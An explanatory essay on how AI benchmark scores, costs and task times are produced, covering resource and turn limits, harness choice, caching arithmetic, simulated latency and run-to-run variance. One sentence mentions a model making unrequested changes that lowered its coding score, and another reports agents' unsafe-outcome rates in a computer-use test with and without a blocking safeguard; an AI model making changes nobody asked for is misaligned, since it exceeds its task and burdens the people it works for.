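The same limit can also restrict one model more than another. A model that needs many small steps will reach a turn limit more often than one that needs a few large ones, even if both would eventually finish. Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A customer with a deadline may want to know what a model can do in 300 turns, but someone measuring the most a model can do should allow more.

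On another security test, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the usual six-hour limit for Astra and Sol. It says both models are fast enough for this to have little impact. The footnote mentions no such change for the Claude models, however. The table has Sol at 30.3% and Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, so even a small impact could have changed their order.

ARC-AGI-3 stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as a human typically needs. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper justifies this limit by the cost of testing and argues that the effect on scores is negligible, since a model that slow would earn at most 4% for the level anyway. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model that is stopped also misses the later levels, which carry more weight. A model that would have learned slowly and then played well could therefore lose much more.

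### Memory, processors and time-outs

An agentic test also needs a computer where the model can install programs and run code. Evaluators usually give each attempt its own container, an isolated environment with a set share of a larger machine's memory and processing power. If the container runs out of memory, the system shuts it down and the attempt normally fails.

Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, traces the mismatch to how the two systems enforced Terminal-Bench's recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's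 system allowed temporary excesses.

Anthropic measured the effect by running the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. System errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

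Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The success rate changed no more than chance would allow, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for all of the gain. The extra memory also let the model use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

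Resource limits can favour some models over others, as in one task that involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing a standard set of data science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test both how well a model works with few resources and how well it uses a powerful machine, but a single score reported without the resource configuration does not separate the two.

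The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models, so the exact figures may not apply to them. It also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure this.

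Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. By that rule, Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is too small to rely on. However, the benchmark's maintainers have since done a good deal to reduce the problem. In version 2.1, they had already loosened some resource budgets that, according to the data company Snorkel AI, were too tight for certain valid solutions to finish.

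For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. Ryan Marten explains in the release announcement that the team first ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that would not affect the final results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach.

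Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, and it sometimes exceeded the maximum length of a single output. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which Marten acknowledges might have helped. Sonnet 5's score therefore partly reflects how long its outputs were under one particular limit. The maintainers now treat any change to time, memory or processing power as a new version of the benchmark and must retest every model on it.

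### One harness for all models, or the best for each?

Testers can reasonably run every model in one common harness or run each model in the harness that suits it best. A common harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, which is usually what researchers want to know. Running each model in its best harness shows what a customer could achieve with the model and good software around it.

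On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 80.5% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% in OpenAI's harness, Codex. Fable 5 is therefore 0.6 points ahead when each model uses its own company's harness, but 2.7 points behind if its Terminus 2 score is used instead. The margins of error are over 2 points, so chance may explain part of these gaps. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark reports each combination of model and harness because the harness can make such a difference.

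A common harness can still put one company's models at a disadvantage. It may lack a feature those models depend on, or connect to them through an outdated interface. The second problem was one of the complaints about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If so, the models did not have equal access to their own abilities, even though they shared a harness.

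A model's score with the best harness depends on how hard someone looked for that harness, and a developer has much more reason to look for its own model than for a competitor's. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, compared with the official 30.16%. The test presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize restricts access to the others, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Astra's 99.9% reflects an ability that Opus 5 lacks.

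OpenAI used both policies on the same launch page. It reported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score using OpenAI's own harness. For an internal test of safe computer use, it ran Astra and the Claude models in a simple generic harness without the protections in OpenAI's products, and described this as a fair comparison. When OpenAI added one of these protections, Auto-review, which can block an agent's actions, Sol's rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3%. The lower rate is more relevant to someone who uses Sol with Auto-review, but it would be misleading to compare it with the rate for a Claude model tested without an equivalent safeguard.

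The boundary between a model and its harness also changes over time. ARC Prize's original rules allowed a model to use whatever tools its developer ran behind the API, and *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up behind the API too. As developers build these ideas into their services, a common harness can include more of what used to count as outside help.

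Where testers can afford it, the best solution is to publish both scores, because a large gap between them means that a buyer's choice of software deserves as much attention as the choice of model. ARC Prize has adopted this approach and promises in its testing policy to report results for each harness separately, with a clear label. However, the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that does not name the harness. It lists 99.95% for GPT-6, 30.16% for Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The GPT-6 figure matches the Provider Adapter result, while the other two are Standard harness scores. For newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, at 97.72%, readers cannot tell from the column which harness was used.

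## How is the cost of a benchmark task worked out?

ARC Prize published a cost beside each of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, and several other testers do the same, usually as an average cost per task. The tester records how many tokens the model used, multiplies them by the developer's list prices, adds any charges for tools such as web search, and divides the total by the number of tasks attempted:

cost per task = (uncached input × its price + cache writes × their price + cached input × its price + output × its price + tool charges) ÷ tasks attempted

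Output is everything the model writes, including private reasoning that the customer may never see. Input is everything it reads, and an agent has read most of its input before, since the harness has to send the whole conversation again at every step. Developers therefore let customers store processed text in a cache. Storing text costs more than ordinary input, but reusing it costs far less. Franzen lists these prices for three of Anthropic's models:

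| Price per million tokens | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | $10 | $8 | $4 |
| Cache write (kept 5 minutes / 1 hour) | $12.50 / $20 | $10 / $16 | $5 / $8 |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | $50 | $40 | $20 |

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The finished conversation is 200,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 10.1 million tokens, because it sent the first 2,000 a hundred times, the next 2,000 ninety-nine times, and so on. At Fable 5.2's prices, that input would cost $80.80 without a cache. With a cache that works perfectly, storing the 200,000 tokens for five minutes at a time would cost $2.00, and rereading the other 9.9 million would cost $1.98.

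### A worked example

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* has enough figures to try the formula on a real test. The firm ran the model at max effort on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, and the model used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. The cost depends heavily on how much of the input came from the cache:

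| | No input cached | All input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $226,400 | $5,660 |
| Output | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Total | $237,400 | $16,660 |

The lower total can't be reached in practice, because the model has to process each piece of text once before it can reuse it. Both totals also use Fable's price for every token, although a safety filter sends some requests to a cheaper model.

The caching assumption affects the calculated cost more than any other. Each percentage point of input billed at the cached price instead of the full price saves about $2,200, so a shift of five points saves as much as all of the output costs.

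Artificial Analysis puts the cost at $26.54 per task. The tasks and repeats listed for each benchmark in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* come to 6,252 attempts. If each attempt cost $26.54, the total would be about $166,000, and a total that high would mean that only a third of the input came from the cache.

Artificial Analysis gets the $26.54 figure by working out an average cost for each benchmark and then weighting those averages by each benchmark's share of the index. Two sets of fairly short questions make up 4,000 of the 6,252 attempts but have only 25% of the weight. FrontierCode 2.0, where each task is a long coding session, makes up 6% of the attempts and has 15% of the weight. The weighted figure is therefore probably well above the total bill divided by the number of attempts, and the total bill can't be worked out from it.

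To account for caching, Artificial Analysis combines the token counts from the developer's API with live measurements of the model's typical cache hit rate, the share of input that comes from the cache. It uses this typical rate instead of the rate from its own test because Anthropic's cheaper cache option keeps text for only five minutes, so a delay between steps could make one test unusually expensive.

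The result estimates what a typical customer would pay for the same work, not what Artificial Analysis paid. The estimate can change without anyone rerunning the test. The typical rate may not suit every benchmark. On one of the nine, for example, agents can take up to 500 turns per task, and a session that long could reuse a larger share of its input than ordinary use does.

Costs from different versions of the index are not comparable either. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost by the number of tasks. In September it put Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task at max effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists $10.85, although Anthropic's prices for the model are the same. Comparing the old $3.76 with Fable 5.2's $26.54 would greatly exaggerate the difference in cost between the two models.

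### What the figure leaves out

A cost of this kind is a simulated figure, calculated from recorded tokens and assumed prices. A Princeton leaderboard for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, lets readers enter their own token prices and recalculates the costs. Some published costs are closer to the amount billed. Artificial Analysis says in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* that it reports the cost recorded during the run if it can't rebuild an agent's token counts from its logs, or if the model's price depends on prompt length.

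List prices are a poor measure of what a developer spends on computing. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, a difference that is separate from any change in how much computing each token needs. A price cut lowers the cost per task even if the model does the same work.

Many customers don't pay list prices. The Coding Agent Index uses pay-per-token prices and excludes consumer plans, so its costs don't apply directly to a programmer with a monthly subscription. Cognition calculates FrontierCode costs at list prices "including public discounts", which leaves out any discounts that large customers have negotiated privately. Some customers pay more than the standard price for faster output. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

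Failed requests can also make a reported cost incomplete. Artificial Analysis retries a request up to 30 times if the API fails, and a cost based only on the successful attempt would omit any tokens the others used. On the coding index, it excludes attempts with missing cost records from the average. This is better than counting them as free, but it could still distort the average if records are missing more often for long attempts.

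The tester also has to provide a computer for the agent to work on. Artificial Analysis uses the company e2b for this in most of its agentic tests, but Artificial Analysis's cost formula covers only tokens. Leaving out the computer makes little difference for Fable 5.2, at $26.54 per task, but it could matter for a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.04 per task in June.

When a second model takes over some tasks (fallback), the cost can be harder to interpret because the total covers two models with different prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that running Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,200, including the charges for Opus 4.8, which took over on 9% of the tasks. That total fairly reflects what a customer would pay, but it isn't the cost of Fable 5 alone.

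### Effort and cost on FrontierCode 2.0

The effort level can change the cost of a task more than the choice of model. Franzen, citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2, reports that the model cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode 2.0 task at high effort and $44.70 at max, while Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 at max. At those rates, running Fable 5.2 once on all 132 tasks would cost about $890 at high effort and $5,900 at max.

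Fable 5.2 scored lower at max effort than at xhigh, even though max cost $5,000 more. The unrequested changes that lowered Fable 5.1's score at high effort levels may also explain this result.

Anthropic's headline score of 49.1% was measured at xhigh effort, so it shouldn't be paired with the $6.72 cost, which goes with a lower score at high effort. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2's score at high effort was nearly identical to Opus 5.5's at max effort. Fable 5.2 therefore did about as well for roughly half the cost, even though its standard token prices are twice as high.

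Opus 5.5 must have used many more tokens than Fable 5.2 to cost that much: between two and four times as many, if both models used the same mix of cached input, output and other tokens. The range is wide because Opus 5.5 is half the price for most kinds of token but the same price for cached input.

### Why the price per token misleads

The number of tokens a model needs for a task matters as much as the price per token. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. Models also divide text into tokens differently, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains, so a million tokens is not the same amount of text for every model. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls cost per task the "true north star metric" for model pricing.

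The cost per task also depends on the kind of work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol on the coding index at max effort, so the two cost about the same per task. On the Intelligence Index, which covers a broader mix of work, Astra's output was only about 10% shorter, and each task cost 75% more.

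### Was Fable 5.1 cheaper than Fable 5?

In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 "for typical workloads". The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost 20% more per task at max effort, $3.76 compared with $3.14 for Fable 5.

Anthropic cut the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its other prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis calculated that Fable 5.1 would have cost $5.16 per task without the cut, about $1.40 more than it did. But Fable 5.1 also produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as its predecessor, at $50 per million. The cut saves $0.75 per million cached tokens, so a customer has to reuse about 67 cached tokens to offset the cost of one extra output token.

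Bray (2026) argued in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* that both claims were correct. The article appeared on the blog of Firecrawl, which sells web search and scraping tools. Bray pointed out that Anthropic's estimate came from its customers' traffic at default effort, while Artificial Analysis tested both models at max effort. These settings do differ, since Anthropic's coding tool defaults to high effort and its chat service to medium.

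Caching saved an average of $1.40 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. The discount is $0.75 per million tokens, so the average task reused almost 1.9 million cached tokens. Artificial Analysis also says that most of the input in its agentic tests came from the cache. Bray's other explanation, that the tests barely use caching, therefore can't be right.

The article's own measurements are useful mainly because they show each part of the bill. Bray had each model build the same application twice. The API reports the number of tokens used, and multiplying those counts by the list prices gives the first two rows below. The third row is the rest of the bill.

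| Average cost per build | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $2.13 | $0.53 |
| Output | $2.95 | $3.95 |
| Cache writes and uncached input | $1.80 | $2.52 |
| Total | $6.88 | $7.00 |

The discount saved $1.60, but other costs rose by at least that much. Bray nevertheless reports a saving of 15 to 30%. This seems to be relative to what Fable 5.1 would have cost at the old cache price, because builds with Fable 5.1 cost slightly more on average than those with Fable 5.

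Two builds per model are too few to show which model is cheaper. When Bray ran one prompt three times on the same model, the output ranged from 2,744 to 3,980 tokens. According to the article, all its numbers come from 57 runs costing $26.00, but the builds alone, including two by Opus 5, add up to about $51. The breakdown is still a good illustration of how a large discount can disappear, but it is weak evidence against Anthropic's estimate.

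Fable 5.1 costs less, however, when the two models are compared at the same score. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5 scored 62 at max effort for $3.14 per task. Fable 5.1 also scored 62 at high effort, for $1.43 per task, according to Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Bray. A customer who switched to Fable 5.1 and lowered the effort from max to high would get the same result for less than half the cost, but one who stayed at max would pay more for a better result. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 is cheaper is therefore reasonable for customers who lower the effort level, though the 25% figure depends on traffic that only Anthropic can see.

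### Cost per solved task

The average cost per attempt doesn't reflect how often a model succeeds. The cost per solved task is that average divided by the share of attempts that succeed. For example, a model that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $10 per solved task.

According to Artificial Analysis, a passing solution on FrontierCode can earn anything from 70% to 100%, so the average score gives only a range for the pass rate. A model that averages 45% has passed between 45% and about 64% of its attempts. If Fable 5.2 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at max both scored about 45%, each passing solution cost about $10 to $15 with Fable and $20 to $28 with Opus. At max effort, Fable 5.2 scored below 49.1%, so it passed at most 70% of its attempts and cost at least $63 per passing solution.

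These figures are calculated as if a model that fails a task has the same chance of solving it on the next attempt. But a model may fail some tasks on nearly every attempt, so a customer could pay for many attempts at one of those tasks without getting a solution.

The customer also has to check whether each attempt succeeded, and an engineer's time can cost more than the tokens. For example, a model that costs $1 per attempt and passes 25% of the time would cost $4 per solved task, while one that costs $6 per attempt and passes 60% of the time would cost $10. If checking each attempt costs $20, those totals rise to $84 and about $43, which makes the second model cheaper.

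### Score against cost

Testers often plot score against cost, with one point for each model at each effort level. A point is a poor choice on that benchmark if another point has an equal or better score for less money, or a better score for the same money. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, the upper edge of the plot.

The curve for a single model usually flattens as effort rises. Bray's figures from Artificial Analysis for Fable 5.1, taken a few days after the launch and slightly lower than the launch-day costs, show this clearly:

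| Effort level | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 58 | $0.77 | |
| medium | 60 | $1.00 | $0.12 |
| high | 62 | $1.43 | $0.22 |
| xhigh | 65 | $2.65 | $0.41 |
| max | 66 | $3.69 | $1.04 |

The last column is approximate because the scores are whole numbers. Even so, the final point cost about nine times as much as each of the first two. Whether that point is worth paying for depends on how much a mistake costs the customer. Customers can't make that judgment from a launch table that reports only each model's best score.

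Cost differences between models can be larger still. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 on the index at $0.04 per task, while Fable 5 scored 60 at $3.25, about 80 times as much. Either could be a sensible purchase, for example DeepSeek V4 Pro for sorting millions of simple documents and Fable 5 for repairing a few difficult programs.

The frontier also moves quickly. When Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in late October, Opus 5.5 was at the top end of the benchmark's frontier. Less than two weeks later, Fable 5.2 nearly matched Opus 5.5's score at max effort for about half the cost. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the saving came from Sol's token prices, which were a fifth of Astra's.

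A model's position on one benchmark's curve may not carry over to another benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented SWE-2, the company's own coding model, as 64% cheaper than Fable 5.1 and within one point of it on FrontierCode 1.1, which Cognition owns. In the same announcement, SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If SWE-2 were also 64% cheaper per attempt on that benchmark, it would be only about 26% cheaper per solved task.

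## How is the time per task worked out?

Speed was one of GPT-6 Astra's main selling points. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop software use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so Astra took about 47% less time. But OpenAI's claim begins with "In latency simulations" (latency means delay), so the 40 minutes was calculated rather than measured.

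Companies publish three kinds of time, which can look identical in print. A measured time comes from timing real requests or whole tasks on a live service, usually many of them. A demonstration time is how long a single run took, often one the company shows in a video. A simulated time is calculated from the number of tokens a model used and an assumed speed, usually with an allowance for the time tools take.

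### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's footnote to the OSWorld claim covers only the choice of offline tasks and the source of the Claude scores. OpenAI doesn't give the speeds it assumed, the load on its servers, or how long the virtual computer took to respond to each action. It also gives no time for Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same tasks.

The effort levels are missing too. Both scores match OpenAI's results table, which lists each model's best score at any effort level, so the times were probably measured at the levels that produced those scores. If so, Sol needed 75 minutes for its highest score, and a customer might have got a slightly lower score much sooner.

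OpenAI had explained more in March in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, which describes that model as faster than GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-bench Pro and outlines the method in a note. OpenAI estimates the time by simulating its models' production behavior offline. The estimate accounts for the time tools spend running code and the tokens the model reads and writes. OpenAI did this at effort levels from none to xhigh, which is more informative than giving one time per model.

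OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, from the same month, has almost the same note for two smaller models, with effort levels from low to xhigh. In both notes, OpenAI warns that real latency "may vary substantially" and depends on many factors outside the simulation. It doesn't name those factors or give speeds, hardware, server load or a formula, so readers know what went into the estimate but can't reproduce it. OpenAI probably used a similar method for Astra, though it doesn't say so.

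### The formula

The time for a whole task is the sum of three delays in every turn, or exchange between the model and its tools:

time per task = sum over all turns of (time to first token + output tokens ÷ generation speed + tool time)

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. It includes network delay, any time spent queuing at the developer's servers, and the time the model takes to process its input.

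Suppose an agent takes 100 turns to finish a task. In each turn it waits 2 seconds for the first token, writes 300 tokens at 50 per second, and uses a tool for 4 seconds. Each turn takes 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 seconds, so the task takes 20 minutes. If the generation speed doubles, writing takes 3 seconds instead of 6 and the task takes 15 minutes. Doubling the speed saves only a quarter of the time because the 6 seconds of waiting and tool use in each turn don't change. An agent that needed half as many turns would finish in 10 minutes at the original speed.

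OpenAI sells a Fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price. If the extra speed applied only to generation, a customer with the task above would pay double for the tokens and save five minutes.

When an agent runs several tools at once, the turn lasts only as long as the slowest of them. OpenAI therefore prefers to count "tool yields", the number of times a model stops to wait for tools, which it considers a better proxy for latency than the number of tool calls. An agent that calls three tools together and then three more has made six calls but only two yields.

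According to the formula, Astra could have saved its 35 minutes on OSWorld by taking fewer turns, writing less in each turn, generating text faster, or some combination of these, but the claim doesn't specify which. A customer would want to know, because a model that needs fewer turns keeps that advantage when the servers are busy, while generation speed depends on how OpenAI runs them.

OpenAI also reported at the Astra launch that the model completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as "the current GPT‑5.6 Sol experience" on Mind2Web, a test of browser use. But OpenAI had also updated the Codex harness to make computer use faster, and the figure combines the effects of both changes. OpenAI doesn't report how fast Sol runs in the updated harness, so readers can't tell how much of the gain requires the new model.

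### Times in demonstrations

OpenAI's launch page also has clips of Astra at work, with a time for each. According to a footnote, these are the elapsed times of the runs shown, and the clips are edited excerpts. Each time describes a single run that OpenAI chose to publish. The same model could make a mistake on its next attempt and need twice as long. The length of a clip doesn't reliably show how long the run took, either. In March, OpenAI labelled one GPT-5.4 video as not sped up and another as sped up "for illustrative purposes".

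### Two calculations that readers can check

Artificial Analysis also calculates times, but it publishes enough figures for readers to follow the arithmetic. Its AA-Briefcase benchmark consists of long office projects that produce work such as financial models and board presentations. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that Claude Fable 5 would take around 28.5 minutes per task. The model wrote about 139,000 tokens per task, which takes 25.5 minutes at about 91 tokens per second, and its tools ran for about another 3.1 minutes.

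Fable 5 was unavailable when Artificial Analysis published this estimate. Evaluators can therefore calculate the time per task for a model that nobody can currently run, if someone recorded its token use and speed earlier.

Tools took only about 12% of the total time across the models in that test, compared with a third in the invented example. Doubling the generation speed would cut Fable 5's time on these projects by about 45%. A faster model would help less when tools take up more of the time, as they would for a programmer whose test suite takes ten minutes to run.

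For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis uses a simpler calculation, which divides output tokens by speed and leaves tool time out altogether. Artificial Analysis lists these results for Astra in late November:

| Effort level | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Tokens per second | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 49 | 3.1 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 46 | 6.6 |
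| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 48 | 8.0 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 47 | 9.4 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 45 | 19.2 |

The speed hardly changes between levels, so nearly all of the extra time comes from extra tokens. Going from xhigh to max doubles the time and raises the score by two points.

The minutes in the table must be weighted averages. The index involves 6,252 attempts, so 54.3 million tokens is under 9,000 per attempt, or about three minutes at 45 tokens per second. The average can reach 19.2 minutes only if the long agentic tasks have much more weight, as they do in Artificial Analysis's cost per task. The times the firm reported in June aren't comparable with Astra's, because it calculated them by dividing the total time by the number of tasks. They were 6.4 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took longer because it wrote more tokens.

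A calculated time can also change without a new test. Artificial Analysis listed 22.2 minutes for Astra at max effort, then 19.2 minutes two weeks later. The token count was 54.3 million both times, but the time fell because the measured speed of OpenAI's service had risen from 39 to 45 tokens per second.

### Timing a live service

Those speeds come from tests that Artificial Analysis runs on each service every six hours, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm sends prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and also runs agentic tasks that take several turns. It sends several requests at once to imitate ordinary use, and gives every service the same prompts in a given round. It takes the median for each type of work in each round, then averages the medians over five days, which limits the effect of one slow afternoon.

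Since a revision on 3 November, the firm has calculated output speed over the whole request, including the wait for the first token. Using this speed in the formula above and also adding the time to first token would count the wait twice. A request that fails because of the service counts as a speed of zero, so an unreliable service looks slower.

Artificial Analysis sends all its requests from one Google data centre region in the central United States, which may favour companies with servers nearby. A company might also give a well-known tester better service than its customers get. Artificial Analysis forbids this, including routing its requests to reserved hardware or processing them in unusually small batches, which would make each request faster. It checks by comparing its main account with independent ones.

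The most direct approach is to time the entire task. For its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and reports the average wall-clock time (time elapsed on an ordinary clock) per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, this is the time a user spends on the whole workflow, "not just raw model latency". It includes time spent running tools and any delays in the harness. It also depends on how busy the developer's servers were during the runs, so a model tested on a busy day could look slow.

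### Why simulate at all?

Researchers had reason to prefer calculated times to measured ones well before the launches of 2026. In *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether larger models were worth their extra running costs. They couldn't tell by timing the companies' services, because each company used its own hardware and software, and heavy load made some services take up to twice as long.

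They proposed the idealized runtime, which is how long a request would take on specified hardware and software with no other users. For a single request, it has two parts:

idealized runtime = time to process the prompt + (output tokens − 1) × time per token

The formula subtracts one because the model produces its first token at the end of the prompt stage. To find the two speeds, the researchers built copies of ten models from their reported designs and timed a small number of requests on Nvidia A100 chips. They didn't need the trained models, because the values inside a model don't affect how long the arithmetic takes. For a given prompt length, the time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of output tokens.

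The method changed which models looked efficient. OpenAI's davinci often had one of the best trade-offs between speed and ability when judged by measured times, but never when judged by idealized runtime. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that davinci had looked efficient because of how OpenAI ran its service, not because of the model's design.

OpenAI's latency simulations are based on how its models behave in production, so they presumably reflect its own hardware and software. They don't compare different companies' models on equal terms. Outsiders can't calculate an idealized runtime for Astra, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size.

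### Long prompts

The 2023 formula also relied on prompts being short. A model of this type compares each token with all the earlier ones, so part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Narayanan and colleagues could ignore that part because davinci accepted at most 2,048 tokens. Current models accept about a million, and an agent's conversation grows with every turn.

Epoch AI tested the effect with prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply, so most of the wait on the longest prompts was time spent processing the input. It sent one request at a time and shuffled the lengths so that a busy period wouldn't affect only the long prompts. The results still varied, especially for Claude Opus 5, probably because of queues and routing.

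Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt slowed GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.14 seconds when the prompt was 100,000 tokens long and by 0.32 seconds when it was a million. Claude Sonnet 5 slowed by 0.13 seconds at either length. Epoch AI fitted the data in three ways, two of which allowed for queues, which can only make a request slower. The difference between the two companies' models remained in all three.

Astra's wait grows with the length of the input, as Sol's does, but is longer. Epoch AI's fitted curves put the wait at about 2.5 seconds for Astra and 1.2 for Sol at 50,000 tokens, and about 27 and 18 seconds at 850,000. Faster input processing is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's advantage on OSWorld. The remaining possible explanations are fewer turns, shorter replies, faster generation or quicker tools.

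A single figure for time to first token can be badly wrong for a long task. If the wait in the invented example were 18 seconds instead of 2, each turn would take 28 seconds, and doubling the generation speed would save only 11% of the time. Which of two models starts replying sooner can also depend on the length of the input. GPT-6.1 Sol takes a second longer than GPT-6 Sol to start replying at 50,000 tokens, but over two seconds less at 850,000.

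Most agents will wait less than these tests suggest. Epoch AI prevented the models from reusing more than about the first 2,000 tokens from a cache, whereas an agent normally reuses most of its conversation. Codex also shortens the conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens, unless the user changes the setting.

### Choosing a figure

Someone choosing an agent for daily work needs wall-clock times, preferably measured on their own tasks in the harness they will use. Narayanan and colleagues also recommend measured latency for end users, who have to wait for a slow service whatever the cause. Idealized runtime is better for researchers who want to compare model designs. A demonstration time shows that a model can finish a task that quickly, but not how often it does.

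Simulated times are most useful for estimating the effect of one change, such as a lower effort level or a faster service, because everything else in the calculation can stay the same. For the same reason, the 47% in OpenAI's OSWorld claim is more reliable than the 40 minutes. If OpenAI assumed a faster service than customers get, both models' times would be too short, but the ratio between them might change very little. A customer can reasonably expect Astra to finish such tasks sooner than Sol, but the 40-minute figure isn't reliable enough for planning a working day or for comparison with a wall-clock time for another company's model.

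## How many runs lie behind a score, and how uncertain is it?

If OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra again on the same tasks, with the same harness and effort level, it would probably get a slightly different score. A published score is only an estimate of a model's average performance. Whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference between models depends on how precise the estimates are, which depends mostly on the number of tasks and runs.

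### Why the same model gets different scores

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely token, its replies can differ between runs because computers round numbers as they calculate. The rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic, which can vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

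An agent reads its own earlier output at every step, so a small difference between runs can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the open model Qwen3-32B at a task from the web framework Django, both at temperature 0. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

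Tools and time limits add more variation, since a command that finishes just in time on one run may be too slow on the next. Anthropic stopped using the Terminus 2 harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1 partly because, at xhigh effort, it had 2.7 times as many time-outs as the mini-SWE-agent harness, which made the scores noisier. The Terminal-Bench team reports less noise in version 4.0, for which it recalibrated each task's resources.

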